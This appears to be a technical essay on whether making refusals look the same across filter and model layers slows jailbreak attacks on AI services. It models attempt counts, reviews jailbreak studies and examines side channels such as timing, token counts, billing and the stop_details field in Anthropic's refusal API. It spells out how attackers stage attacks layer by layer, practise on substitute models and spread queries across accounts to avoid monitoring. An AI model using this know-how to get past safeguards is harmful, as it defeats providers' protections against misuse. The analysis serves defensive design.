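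The result should also be a curve of success rate against number of queries, rather than a single percentage. Two groups might both eventually reach 70%, one after 5,000 queries and the other after 500,000, and that difference matters a great deal if the provider closes accounts after a few hundred refusals. A third group could get a uniform refusal with a small leak, such as a slight difference in response time, since that is the best most real services could hope for.

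### How many attempts the layer information saves

Without such an experiment, a simple model gives some idea of what to expect. In this model, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three layers, independently of the other two, and the attacker can reuse any trick that gets past a layer.

The totals are then the same as in the earlier example with 100 tricks per layer, but they are averages instead of upper limits. An attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt needs about 300 attempts. If the attacker can see only complete success, the total rises to about 1,000,000, because the chance of passing every layer at once is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100.

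To get through k layers that each let through a share p of attempts, an attacker needs an average of k/p attempts if refusals reveal which layer blocked each one, and 1/p^k if they don't. Uniform refusals can therefore add a lot of protection when the layers are strong, but very little when they are weak. If three layers each let through 1 attempt in 100, hiding the layer multiplies the average number of attempts by about 3,333. If they each let through half of all attempts, it raises the average from 6 to 8.

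By the same numbers, the attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes. After 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can see which layer blocked each request succeeds about 99.7% of the time, and one who can't succeeds 0.1% of the time. After ten million attempts, both would almost certainly have succeeded.

The saving comes from keeping partial progress. Simon (1962) illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, both have to put down their work, and the first watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart. The second builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Simon estimates that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

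Simon's stable units stay finished, but a trick that worked on one layer may stop working once the attacker adds a trick for the next. If each earlier trick kept working only half the time, the staged attacker would need about 700 attempts instead of 300. If getting past a layer were pure luck, with nothing to reuse, both attackers would need a million attempts, and knowing which layer had acted would not help. The staged attack in STACK falls between full reuse and pure luck, since its parts carried over to new requests but interfered with each other.

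### The same model in bits of information

Information theory offers another way to see where the factor comes from. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is far more likely than the other, hearing it tells you less, because you could have guessed it. For a "yes" with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

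When the attacker works on a single visible layer, p is 1/100 and each response carries about 0.08 bits of information. When the attacker can see only whether a request got past every layer, p is one in a million and each response carries about 0.00002 bits. The attacker already knew that the request would almost certainly fail, so they learn almost nothing from another refusal.

Multiplying this by the number of attempts gives about 24 bits for the staged attacker and 21 bits for the other one. Singling out one combination in a million takes about 20 bits, so both attackers need roughly the same amount of information, and the uniform refusal only makes them collect it more slowly.

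*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on seven language models. The researchers let attackers see different amounts of a model's output and estimated how many bits of information about the attack's success each response revealed. Doubling the number of bits per response roughly halved the number of queries an attacker needed. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

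This held only for attackers who adapted to what they saw. Attackers who kept paraphrasing needed far more queries and gained little from the extra information, which fits the STACK finding that feedback made no difference to PAP. Kaneko and Baldwin did not test refusals from different layers, so their result supports the general relationship but does not measure how much it helps an attacker to know which layer refused.

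### Refusals that are only partly uniform

Real services may hide some differences between refusals and not others. The model can be used to estimate roughly how much protection a service would gain from hiding each combination of differences, again assuming three independent layers that each let through 1 attempt in 100.

| What the attacker can tell | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Which of the three layers acted | 300 |
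| Whether a filter or the model refused, but not which filter | About 300 |
| Only whether an answer had begun before the block | About 10,100 |
| Only complete success | 1,000,000 |

Giving the input and output filters the same stock refusal message does almost nothing to hinder this attack unless the model's own refusals look the same too. The attacker first sees the stock message. When the model refuses in its own words, the attacker knows they have got past the input filter. They keep the trick that worked and vary the rest until the stock message returns, which must now come from the output filter.

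An answer that is cut off partway reveals less about which safeguard blocked the request. The attacker needs about 10,000 attempts to get past the input filter and the model together, then another 100 to get past the output filter. That is about a hundredth of the attempts that a fully uniform refusal would require. A provider that shows answers as the model writes them therefore loses much of the protection, though not all of it.

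### Layers that fail together

So far the layers have failed independently, and in practice they often don't. A clever disguise may fool two filters at once, especially if both are language models trained on similar text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula for two layers that see the same input. If both let through a share p of attempts and their failures have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

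p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p at 1/100 and no correlation, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both layers. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about one in 920. A staged attacker would need about 200 attempts in either case, so with that correlation, hiding which layer blocked a request would multiply the number of attempts needed by less than 5 instead of 50.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how strongly such failures are correlated. The test covered 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. A safeguard should have blocked 560 of them. Four language models judged the actions, alongside a layer of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text.

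Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Someone who tried dangerous actions at random would therefore get one past both judges about once every 19 attempts. Getting past the judges one after the other would also take about 19 attempts, 9 or 10 for each, so hiding which judge had blocked an action would not make the attack take longer.

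The fixed rules and a judge made a better pair than two judges. The rules missed 13.4% alone and the judge 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their failures were independent. By the same calculation, an attacker would need about 17 attempts to beat the layers one at a time and about 80 to beat both at once. Yang found that two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to 1.8 to 2.1, depending on how one counts cases that a safeguard passed on to a human.

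That would suggest that providers should combine safeguards that work in different ways if they want to benefit from a uniform refusal. But nobody in Yang's test was trying to evade the safeguards, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an unfamiliar area, mostly involving cloud systems.

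*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around two older and fairly small models against attackers. Much of the overlap between the safeguards' failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards, excluding the one strong guard model, which blocked nearly everything. Uniform refusals presumably protect the hardest requests most, since few attempts at those get through by luck.

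The same study also gives reason to doubt that a layer has a fixed pass rate. With the guard model in place, one kind of attack succeeded 3% of the time, while another succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to tell, multiplying or combining the results of separate safeguards underestimated what got through the full stack. A provider that measured each layer alone and put the numbers into the model above would probably overestimate how much a uniform refusal adds.

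### Attackers who get only a yes or no

In the model, attempts are also blind guesses, but real attackers can often learn even from very limited feedback. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), attackers learned only whether a classifier had flagged each query. They still got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, using accounts exempt from bans.

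These totals are close to the million in the model, but they come from attacks on a single classifier. The attackers could tell when it had flagged a query, and they dealt with the AI model's own refusals separately. A fully uniform refusal would have hidden that signal by making a flag look the same as a refusal by the AI model. So even though the study gave attackers very restricted feedback, it doesn't show what happens when the layer is hidden. Its results do make it unwise to assume that an attacker with one bit of feedback can only guess.

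UK AISI put the cost of the 660,000 queries at about $330. At that rate, the blind attacker's million attempts would cost only about $500, which wouldn't deter a serious attacker. Protection would have to come from the provider noticing a million blocked requests. The version of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 recommends monitoring for patterns across many requests, because the attack is hard to recognise in any single exchange but triggers many flags.

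A uniform refusal mostly just slows attackers down unless it is combined with that kind of monitoring, which can catch them more easily because the refusal forces them to make many more attempts. McKenzie and colleagues believe that the volume of harmful queries in their tests on Claude Opus 4 would have got their account banned if Anthropic had not approved the work. Attackers can spread queries over many accounts, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open new ones.

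### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who prepares elsewhere avoids both obstacles, because most of the failed attempts happen on their own computer, where they can see everything and nobody is watching. Apart from the tests used to choose candidates, the prepared attack in STACK used only 40 queries to the target for each request, and McKenzie and colleagues expect monitoring to be less likely to catch it than to catch the staged attack.

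In the model, preparation raises the chance that an attempt gets past each layer. If the prepared tricks for each of three layers worked on the real system one time in five, an attacker would need 15 attempts if they could tell which layer blocked each one, and 125 if they couldn't. A uniform refusal would still multiply the number of attempts by about 8, but 125 attempts are easy to hide in ordinary traffic.

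Tricks carry over better when the substitute closely resembles the target. In STACK the filters came from different model families and had quite different instructions, yet a third of the requests still got through. But the prepared attack relied on the output filter reading the complete answer. McKenzie and colleagues write that it would not have worked against a filter that checks the answer while the model is writing it, as the filters on many commercial services do.

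Attackers can also use a service's own responses to build a better substitute. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites 2016 research showing that someone with enough queries can approximate a hidden model that returns only its final verdict. More detailed responses make this much faster. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) compared attackers on seven classification tasks. Attackers who saw only the classifier's verdict needed up to 200 times as many queries to find its decision boundary as those who also got a counterfactual, an altered version of their input that would have received the opposite verdict.

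These were ordinary classifiers, not chatbot safeguards, but the finding matters for refusals that try to be helpful. A refusal that suggested an acceptable rewording would be very useful to an honest user, but it would also be a kind of counterfactual. Gaikwad found a related problem with classifiers that decline to decide borderline cases. Declining works well against people who already know the classifier and want to slip just past its limit, but someone who doesn't know it yet learns from each such response that the limit is close.

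If an input filter is also publicly available as a moderation tool, an attacker can test prompts on it directly instead of using a substitute. With the numbers above, getting past that filter would take about 100 attempts on the tool. The attacker would then need about 10,000 attempts on the chatbot instead of 1,000,000, even if every refusal looked the same. If both filters were publicly available, the attacker would need only about 100 attempts on the chatbot to get past the model itself.

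McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise providers not to release their filters or close relatives of them, whether as downloadable models or as moderation services, and to train them on private data so that substitutes resemble them less. Their own best filter would not meet this standard, since anyone can download Gemma 2 and the paper includes its instructions. Following the advice would also leave small developers who can't build their own filters with weaker ones, because they rely on public moderation tools.

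## What it takes to make every refusal look the same

McKenzie and colleagues end STACK with two suggestions for hiding which layer blocked a request. When a filter blocks a request, the service could prompt the model to write the refusal, so that it reads like one of the model's own. The service could also run every request through all the stages, even after one blocks it, so that the response time doesn't show which one did. They add in their summary that all refusals should have the same format. They devote only a few sentences to the proposal and report no test of it.

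Suppose again that someone asks how to purify a restricted chemical. The input filter flags the request, but the service records the flag and still passes the request to the model. The model answers or declines, and the output filter checks the result. If either filter raised a flag, the service discards what the model wrote, asks it for a short refusal and sends that instead. If the model declined and neither filter raised a flag, the service sends the model's own words. There are still at least seven ways a user can tell which layer blocked the request.

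| What can differ | How it can reveal the layer | What would equalize it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Filters send a fixed text, the model varies its refusals | The model writes every refusal | Invented reasons for false positives |
| Status codes and metadata | A filter block carries a code, a model refusal doesn't | One format, with no sign of a refusal | Applications can't detect blocks |
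| Response time | The input filter blocks before the model has written anything | Run every stage and release all refusals on the same schedule | Computing and waiting |
| Token counts | They show how much text the model wrote | Count only the refusal the user sees | Usage figures no longer match the work done |
| Price | It follows the token counts | One pricing rule for all refusals | Unpaid work or overcharged customers |
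| Partly streamed text | An answer that breaks off had passed the input filter | Hold back every answer until it is complete | Everyone waits |
| The next turn | Some blocks affect later messages | The same consequences after every refusal | Lost context or more blocked messages |

### Refusals written by the model

A refusal that the model writes on instruction may still differ from one it writes on its own, which often mentions what the user asked for and may offer a safer alternative. To imitate that, the model has to read the request, and a request designed to trick it may get it to answer. The output filter would therefore have to check these refusals too. If the model doesn't see the request, it can only write a general refusal, and an attacker who collects enough refusals will notice that some never mention the subject.

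False positives create a different difficulty. If the input filter wrongly blocks a question about chlorine in swimming pools, the model has no reason of its own to decline, so it will probably make one up when it writes the refusal. The user may then spend time fixing a problem that doesn't exist. A stock message is less friendly but doesn't mislead the user in this way.

A provider could instead replace the model's own refusals with the stock message. It would then need another classifier to recognise refusals, and many replies fall somewhere between refusing and complying. A safe-completion from GPT-5 may contain part of what the user wanted, which would be lost if the stock message replaced it.

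Identical wording also can't hide how often a request fails. The model doesn't always refuse the same request, so repeating it may get an answer, which shows that the input filter accepts that text. The service could store refused requests and refuse them again, but changing a word would make the request look new, and an honest user who was refused by chance would never get an answer to that request.

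### Status codes, token counts and price

Software that uses a model through an API (the interface for programs) relies more on codes than on the wording of a response. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, returns an error when a filter blocks the request. When a filter blocks the answer, the response instead includes a note that the content filter ended it. A refusal by the model itself is ordinary text and would include neither the error nor the note.

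To make these match, the provider must either drop the codes or add one to the model's refusals, which again requires recognising those refusals. Dropping the codes is simpler, but then a developer's program can't distinguish a refusal from an answer. It can't count false positives or switch to a fallback model, usually a less capable one, to answer the blocked request. It might even save the refusal as the requested translation or summary.

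Token counts can also reveal which safeguard blocked a request. If the input filter blocks it before the model starts, the model writes nothing. A model refusal may take 50 tokens, and an answer that the output filter stops can run to several hundred. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure customers pay only for the evaluation when a filter blocks the request, but they also pay for the text already written when a filter blocks the answer. Anthropic also charges for some refusals and not for others.

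A provider could count and bill only the refusal that the user sees, and cover the cost of the discarded text. An attacker could then run up the provider's costs by making it generate long answers that it discards. A higher flat price for every refusal would cover this, but honest customers would also pay it when a safeguard blocks a harmless request by mistake.

### Why running every stage doesn't equalize the time

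When a service runs every request through every stage, some requests take longer than others, because the model may decline in one second or write for ten. If the input filter had flagged a request, the refusal would come back quickly if the model declined and slowly if it answered. In one respect this is worse than blocking at the input filter, which tells the attacker nothing about the later layers. If the delay shows what the model did, the attacker can start developing attacks against the model before getting past the input filter.

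The service therefore has to release refusals at a time that doesn't depend on how it processed the request. A refusal can't go out before the layer that caused it has acted, so every refusal has to take as long as the slowest one.

Research on a related leak shows that even a narrower form of uniformity takes a lot of work. Many requests begin with the same long text, such as an application's instructions, so providers store and reuse the computation for that opening. The first word of the answer then arrives sooner, which can let an attacker infer that someone else has used the same opening. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, cite an audit that found such sharing between users on 7 of 17 commercial APIs. Providers have since restricted it to requests from the same account. In tests for *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), the timing signal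 stayed strong over time unless the researchers turned on a safeguard against such probing.

*Mirage* (2026) proposes to keep using stored computation but delay the response until it looks like a slow one, because the customer can see the delay but not the work. Similarly, a service that has already blocked a request can write a short refusal and wait instead of running the model. This saves computation but not the user's time, and the service still has to choose a convincing delay. A fixed delay would be detectable at busy hours, when the model's own refusals slow down and the timed ones don't. Skipping the model also leaves no computation from that request to reuse, which could affect the speed of later requests.

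Sun and Xiao's system handles busy hours by using the current queue to estimate when the first word would have arrived without the stored computation. In tests on up to eight copies of a model, their timing classifier could no longer detect reuse beyond measurement noise. On two workloads, the system kept about 98% of its unprotected throughput. A simpler defence, which padded response times until an attacker could guess correctly at most 55% of the time, added between 0.83 and about 2 seconds per request.

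The researchers also had to make the choice of machine, the token counts and the bill match across refusals. They note that any rate limit based on those counts must match too. They did not address small numerical differences in the output. The protection also assumes that customers can't detect the load from other customers' requests. The researchers tried to detect it on APIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found nothing they could distinguish from noise.

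Hiding which layer blocked a request is harder than the problem Sun and Xiao address. They know what the slow case looks like, because it is the same request with a stretch of known length computed again, but a service that blocks a request early doesn't know how long the model's answer would have been.

### What a million requests would cost

The added delay and expense depend on the service, but assumed figures give an idea of the scale. Suppose a service receives a million requests. The input filter blocks 1% of them, or 10,000, after 0.1 seconds. The model declines another 1%, and the output filter blocks so few that we can ignore them. An answer has 500 tokens, takes 10 seconds to write and costs the provider one cent. A refusal has 50 tokens, takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent. For now, the service sends each answer only when it is complete.

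At first the provider spends $9,800 on answers and $10 on the model's refusals. Running the 10,000 blocked requests through the model adds at most $100, and writing refusals for them adds $10, which raises the bill by about 1.1%.

Users whose requests the input filter blocked now wait about 11 seconds instead of 0.1. The model's own refusals used to arrive after about one second, and the service has to delay them by another 10 so that they take equally long. Across 20,000 refusals, users wait a total of 58 hours longer.

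The extra computing adds little to the bill when the input filter blocks few requests, but if it blocked 15% of them, the bill would rise by about a fifth. Some services already pay for part of this computing because they run the input filter alongside the model. When the filter blocks a request, the model has already started on the answer, and finishing it costs less than a full run. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, lets its customers run checks either before the model starts or alongside it. It suggests checking first where speed matters, because an early block avoids an unnecessary call to the model.

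These figures are for a model that only writes text. If the model can also send emails or delete files, the service can't let a blocked request go ahead just to get the timing right. It would have to simulate the actions or handle such requests differently, which might be noticeable.

### Streaming makes everyone wait

Cloud providers already offer ways to check streamed text before users see it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which Amazon's cloud service scans each piece of an answer before sending it. A faster mode sends text immediately, so users may see harmful passages before the scan reaches them. Microsoft Azure offers the same choice, and the warning in its faster mode can come up to about 1,000 characters late.

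Some developers dislike even the short delays of the careful mode. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the programming toolkit AI SDK, covers complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. Users report that switching to the faster mode fixes this.

The checking itself takes very little time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until a filter approves it, while the model writes the next one. At most of the simulated writing speeds, this added 36 milliseconds to an average answer, compared with 576 if the model paused for every check. The filters measured in *Predict, Don't React* took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and holding text back mainly delayed the first words.

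But holding back one sentence at a time doesn't hide the output filter. If the filter approves three sentences and blocks the fourth, the user never sees the harmful sentence but still sees the answer break off.

To hide the stop completely, the service has to hold back the whole answer until the model has finished writing it and the output filter has approved it. With the assumed figures, a user would wait 10 seconds for the first words instead of half a second. That adds up to almost 2,600 hours of extra waiting for the 980,000 answered requests, compared with 58 hours for the refused ones.

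*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a streaming filter that gives exactly the same result as a specified check of the whole buffered answer, but only for a narrow policy declared in advance. Unlike a trained classifier, the filter can't recognise paraphrases or judge context.

Holding back only the opening of each answer would delay users less than holding back the whole answer. Yu and colleagues' filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, so a delay of about a second could hide most of the stops. The filter also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. However, these answers came from test collections, and an attacker who wants to see the stop can ask for something harmless first, so that the harmful part comes after the opening.

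When the output filter stops an answer partway, the service could have the model add a short explanation of why it won't continue. Models sometimes stop and explain themselves this way without a filter, so the attacker would find it harder to tell whether the filter or the model had stopped the answer. The attacker would still know that the input filter had let the request through.

### What happens after a refusal

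After a model refusal, the user can usually continue the conversation. An input filter that reads the whole conversation may block the next message as well, because the text that triggered it is still there. If "thanks" gets a friendly reply after one refusal but is blocked after another, the two refusals probably came from different layers.

The service could prevent this by deleting every refused exchange before the layers read the next message. The model then couldn't discuss the refusal, and the user might have to repeat information from the deleted message. Ending the conversation after every refusal would also be uniform, but it would make a minor misunderstanding with the model much more annoying.

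When McKenzie and colleagues tested GPT-5, one of OpenAI's checks ran only after the user had received the full answer. If this check found something harmful, it triggered stricter moderation that blocked later harmful answers sooner. An attacker who received one answer and was then cut off could infer that the input filter and the model had both let the earlier request through. OpenAI could run the check before sending the answer, but users would again have to wait. It could instead delay the stricter moderation until the attacker can no longer connect it with a particular message, though that would leave a dangerous user unrestricted for longer.

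### Reference numbers, delayed reports and verified customers

A provider whose refusals hide which safeguard blocked a request could still share that information more slowly or selectively. How safe this is depends on what an attacker would learn by signing up as a customer.

A refusal could carry a reference number that lets support staff look up which layer acted, much as OpenAI already asks for a request ID. The number should be random and appear on every response, since a number that appeared only on filter blocks would reveal the layer. If staff tell customers which layer acted, an attacker can find out the same way, but only as fast as support replies. In the earlier example with 100 tricks per layer, a staged attack would need up to 300 replies, and that many complaints about blocked weapons questions from one customer should attract attention.

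Staff could also correct a false positive without explaining it, which may be all an honest customer wants. If one in a hundred of the 10,000 users blocked by the input filter wrote in, and each case took ten minutes, staff would spend about 17 hours on these cases for every million requests.

Another option is to tell customers which layer blocked each request, but only a day later. This would do little against someone with 100 ready-made tricks, who could send them all at once, read the results the next day and get through three layers in about three days. It would do much more against an attack like the one in STACK, which improved a piece of text against the input filter over 1,024 rounds, each building on the last. At one round a day, that would take almost three years. A day's delay is usually acceptable to developers who want to know whether false positives are increasing, but not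 to someone whose application has just stopped working.

Weekly totals for each layer reveal less about any single request, although a customer who sends only one kind of request that week can still tell from the totals which layer blocked it. The provider could prevent this by combining figures from many customers, but a small developer would then learn very little about their own application.

Giving verified customers full details about a refusal would help people whose legitimate work often triggers filters, such as security researchers and biologists, but it would also help any attacker who passed the verification. Weaknesses in OpenAI's customer checks let McKenzie and colleagues get around the stricter moderation on GPT-5 by starting conversations that the company didn't connect with their earlier ones.

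Even when the customer is genuine, other people may be using the account. Sun and Xiao point out that resellers put many users behind one account, attackers steal credentials, and AI agents send requests nobody reviews. A developer might also copy the details into an error message that every end user can read.

Limiting how many explanations each account receives would reduce the damage. With 20 a month, an honest developer could look into the occasional false positive, while a staged attack of 300 attempts would take 15 months on one account. An attacker with several verified accounts could go faster, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well identity checks prevent this. A security firm that triggers dozens of blocks a day would need a much larger allowance, which would make its account worth stealing.

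## The Claude API, which names the policy area and charges for some refusals

Anthropic's API gives developers much more information about a refusal than McKenzie and colleagues consider safe. Developers can tell whether a filter or the model declined the request, and after a filter block they can usually see the policy category too. Since September 2026, Anthropic has also charged in some subject areas for requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything. The charge is meant to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive.

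### Three formats for a refusal

Every successful response from the Claude API has a field called stop_reason, which records why the text ended. After an ordinary answer, its value is "end_turn". Anthropic lists three formats for refusals:

- When a safety filter blocks the exchange, the developer receives a normal response with the stop_reason "refusal". Its web status code is 200, which means success.
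- When a request fails input or copyright validation, the developer receives an error with the code 400. Ordinary mistakes, such as a setting that the chosen model doesn't accept, produce the same code.
- When Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

Anyone with a developer account, including an attacker, can therefore tell a filter block from a model refusal by reading a single field. In the earlier three-layer model, this distinction alone reduced the number of attempts an attacker needed from a million to about 300.

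Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that model refusals also return the stop_reason "refusal", and that the category shows whether a classifier was responsible. Their guide came out with Fable 5 in June 2026, and the newer documentation contradicts it on this point.

The separate formats help honest developers. The API returns a refusal as a success, so software that checks only for errors will miss it, and Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately. After a filter blocks a message, developers also have to remove or rephrase it before continuing. A program can do this automatically because the stop_reason shows that a filter acted.

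### Why an empty refusal doesn't prove that an input filter acted

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Fable 5 runs classifiers on requests and while it is writing. A refusal with no text does not prove that an input filter blocked the request.

A program can receive the API's answer piece by piece or wait for the complete response. If it waits, and the developer has set the API to try another model after a block, the response can hide when the block happened. When a filter stops the first model partway through its answer, the API discards the unfinished text and the second model starts from the beginning. The result looks the same as when the request is blocked at the first check, and only the record of token counts shows that the first model had written something.

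There may also be no separate input filter, since a single exchange classifier, like the one Cunningham and colleagues described, can block before or after the first word. A developer can't check, because the response has no field for the classifier's name.

This ambiguity hardly protects the service. An attacker mainly wants to know whether a prompt passed the first check, and can usually find out from the token counts or by streaming the answer. A developer who looks only at the final text may mistakenly rewrite a request that had already passed that check.

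### What stop_details contains

After a filter block, the response also has a field called stop_details, with a policy category and a short explanation, such as that the request "could enable cyber harm". Anthropic warns that the wording can change, so programs should display it and not base decisions on it. The table gives the five categories, whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output, and which model takes over when a filter blocks a request to Opus 5.5 in Claude's own apps, according to Anthropic.

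| Category | What the request could involve | Charged before any output | Model that takes over from Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or exploits | No | Opus 4.8 |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes | Opus 5 |
| frontier_llm | Building competing AI models | Yes | Opus 5 |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying out Claude's internal reasoning | Yes | None |
| general_harms | Other parts of the usage policy | No | Not specified |

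The category and explanation are both null (empty) when a refusal doesn't fit any named category. Anthropic describes this as a normal, permanent value, so developers have no reason to wait for a category to appear later. The entire stop_details field is null when the response ended for any reason other than a filter refusal. If Claude itself declined the request, the developer therefore gets no category and has to rely on what Claude wrote.

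The category helps most when the developer would not suspect the cause. A reasoning_extraction refusal usually comes from a prompt that asks Claude to write out its thinking, for example in a "scratchpad" section before the answer or in a field of a data file. The instruction may be in an old tool description. Knowing the category, the developer can find the instruction and delete it, which should solve the problem. With a uniform refusal, they might spend days rewording harmless questions from users.

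Attackers can use the category as well. If someone disguises a question about a pathogen and the refusal changes from bio to general_harms, they may reasonably guess that the biology classifier no longer flags the question and that only a more general check still blocks it. A refusal without a category would look the same before and after the disguise. How much the category helps an attacker depends on how Anthropic chooses it when several classifiers flag the same request, which its documentation doesn't explain.

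### More detail than in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic gave developers only the stop_reason, without a category or an explanation. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a version of the same documentation from around April 2026, still described this format. Both versions announced that future releases would extend the stop_reason "refusal" to all types of refusal. That would have made filter blocks and model refusals look more alike, although Anthropic presented the change as a convenience for programmers, not as a security measure. In late 2026, model refusals were still arriving as ordinary text.

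Anthropic instead disclosed more over time. It publicly documented stop_details on 28 May 2026, at first with only the cyber and bio categories. It added reasoning_extraction when it released Fable 5 on 9 June, and frontier_llm and general_harms later. The frontier_llm safeguard was a special case because Anthropic had at first intended it to work without notifying users, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

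In June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues advised providers not to reveal which safeguard layer blocked a request. Anthropic's later additions reveal the policy area of a block, not the layer, so they don't directly contradict that advice. But an attacker can now see the policy area in addition to everything that was visible in 2025.

### How a request moves to another model

Anthropic seems to disclose so much mainly to support fallback to another model. Claude's own apps switch automatically, but developers who use the API have to turn this on.

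Suppose a developer asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit for testing the company's own server.

1. The developer adds a setting called "fallbacks" to the request. With the value "default", Anthropic chooses the substitute. The developer can also list up to three models to try in order.
2. A filter blocks the request to Fable 5.1 and assigns it the category cyber.
3. The API looks up the recommended substitute for that category. If there is none, as with reasoning_extraction, the refusal stands.
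4. The API runs the same request on the substitute, say Opus 4.8. That model has safeguards of its own and may also refuse.
5. The developer receives one response. It names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered, and a marker at the start records that the request moved from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 because of a refusal in the category cyber. A separate record lists the tokens for each attempt.
6. For about an hour, the API sends later messages in that conversation straight to Opus 4.8, so the customer doesn't keep paying for attempts that the filter would block again.

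If the filter interrupts an answer the user is already reading, the substitute model continues from the visible text. If the substitute is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try later.

The API needs the category in the third step because a substitute model can be acceptable for one subject but not another. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long biological research tasks that worry it most, so Opus 5 may answer biology questions that a filter blocked on a stronger model. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 is also restricted and passes some requests to Opus 4.8. A single substitute for every subject would have to be either weaker than necessary for biology or stronger than Anthropic wants for cybersecurity.

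To keep the category secret, Anthropic would also have to hide which model answered, and customers would no longer know what they were paying for. The switch happens on Anthropic's servers, so the API could use the category without disclosing it, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists which model takes over for which subject. Anyone who sees that Opus 4.8 answered can therefore infer that the cyber filter was responsible. Some developers also need the category to know when a retry is pointless. They have to write the retry themselves because automatic fallback on the server doesn't cover the smaller model Haiku 5.5 or requests submitted in large batches.

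Fallback to another model also reveals which layer blocked the request, because only a filter block triggers it, not a refusal by the first model itself. The filter still keeps the attacker from getting the stronger model's answer, as intended. For an honest customer, a false positive now often means a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

### Which refusals cost money

Anthropic changed its billing rules twice in 2026. On 2 June, it stopped charging for refusals that arrived before any output. According to an early version of its guide to Fable 5, these refusals didn't count against an account's rate limits either. An attacker could then test prompts against the first check without paying for the ones it blocked, although Anthropic could still close the account.

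On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for three categories of refusals that occur before any output: bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction. The customer pays the normal input price of the model that received the request. Refusals before any output stay free in the cyber and general_harms categories and when the category is null, but all of them now count against the rate limits. If a filter stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the request and for the text already delivered, whatever the category.

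Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale", and because it measures "low volumes of false positives" in the three categories. It publishes no figures for either.

Even when false positives are rare, many of the customers charged for refusals may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the biology filter wrongly blocks 100 out of a million requests. If it blocks only 200 requests in total, half of the charges fall on honest customers. The number of false positives also depends on how Anthropic defines them. It describes Fable 5's safeguards as intentionally broad, says that they block a large share of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and advises against using the model for professional biology research. Blocking a legitimate virology question may therefore count as correct, and so could blocking a developer whose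 old prompt asks for a scratchpad.

### What an attacker pays

In late 2026, Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a 1,000-token request costs one cent. Fable 5.2, released in November, is a fifth cheaper. The table applies the Fable 5.1 price to attacks from earlier sections, as if they had all targeted the biology filter. It includes only the cost added by the September rule, so it leaves out attempts that reach the model, which are charged with or without the rule.

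| Attack | Attempts that the input filter blocks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, attacker sees which one acted | About 100 of 300 | About $1 |
| Three layers, uniform refusal | About 990,000 of 1,000,000 | About $9,900 |
| One automated run against the input filter, as in STACK | Up to 250,000 | Up to $2,500 |
| Attack prepared on a substitute, per harmful request | Up to 40 | Up to $0.40 |

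The charge hardly affects attackers who can see which layer stopped them, because they need so few attempts. Anthropic would have to charge about $33 per attempt to make 300 attempts cost $10,000, and no honest customer would accept that price. With uniform refusals, attackers would need so many more attempts that the ordinary price of one cent would be enough. Charging therefore works much better when the layer is hidden, but Anthropic discloses it.

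Charging for refusals is better suited to stopping automated searches. The 20 runs that McKenzie and colleagues made against the input filter would have cost a total of $50,000 at these prices, compared with roughly $1,000 in computing for their whole attack. Targeting such searches fits Anthropic's stated aim of disrupting attacks at scale.

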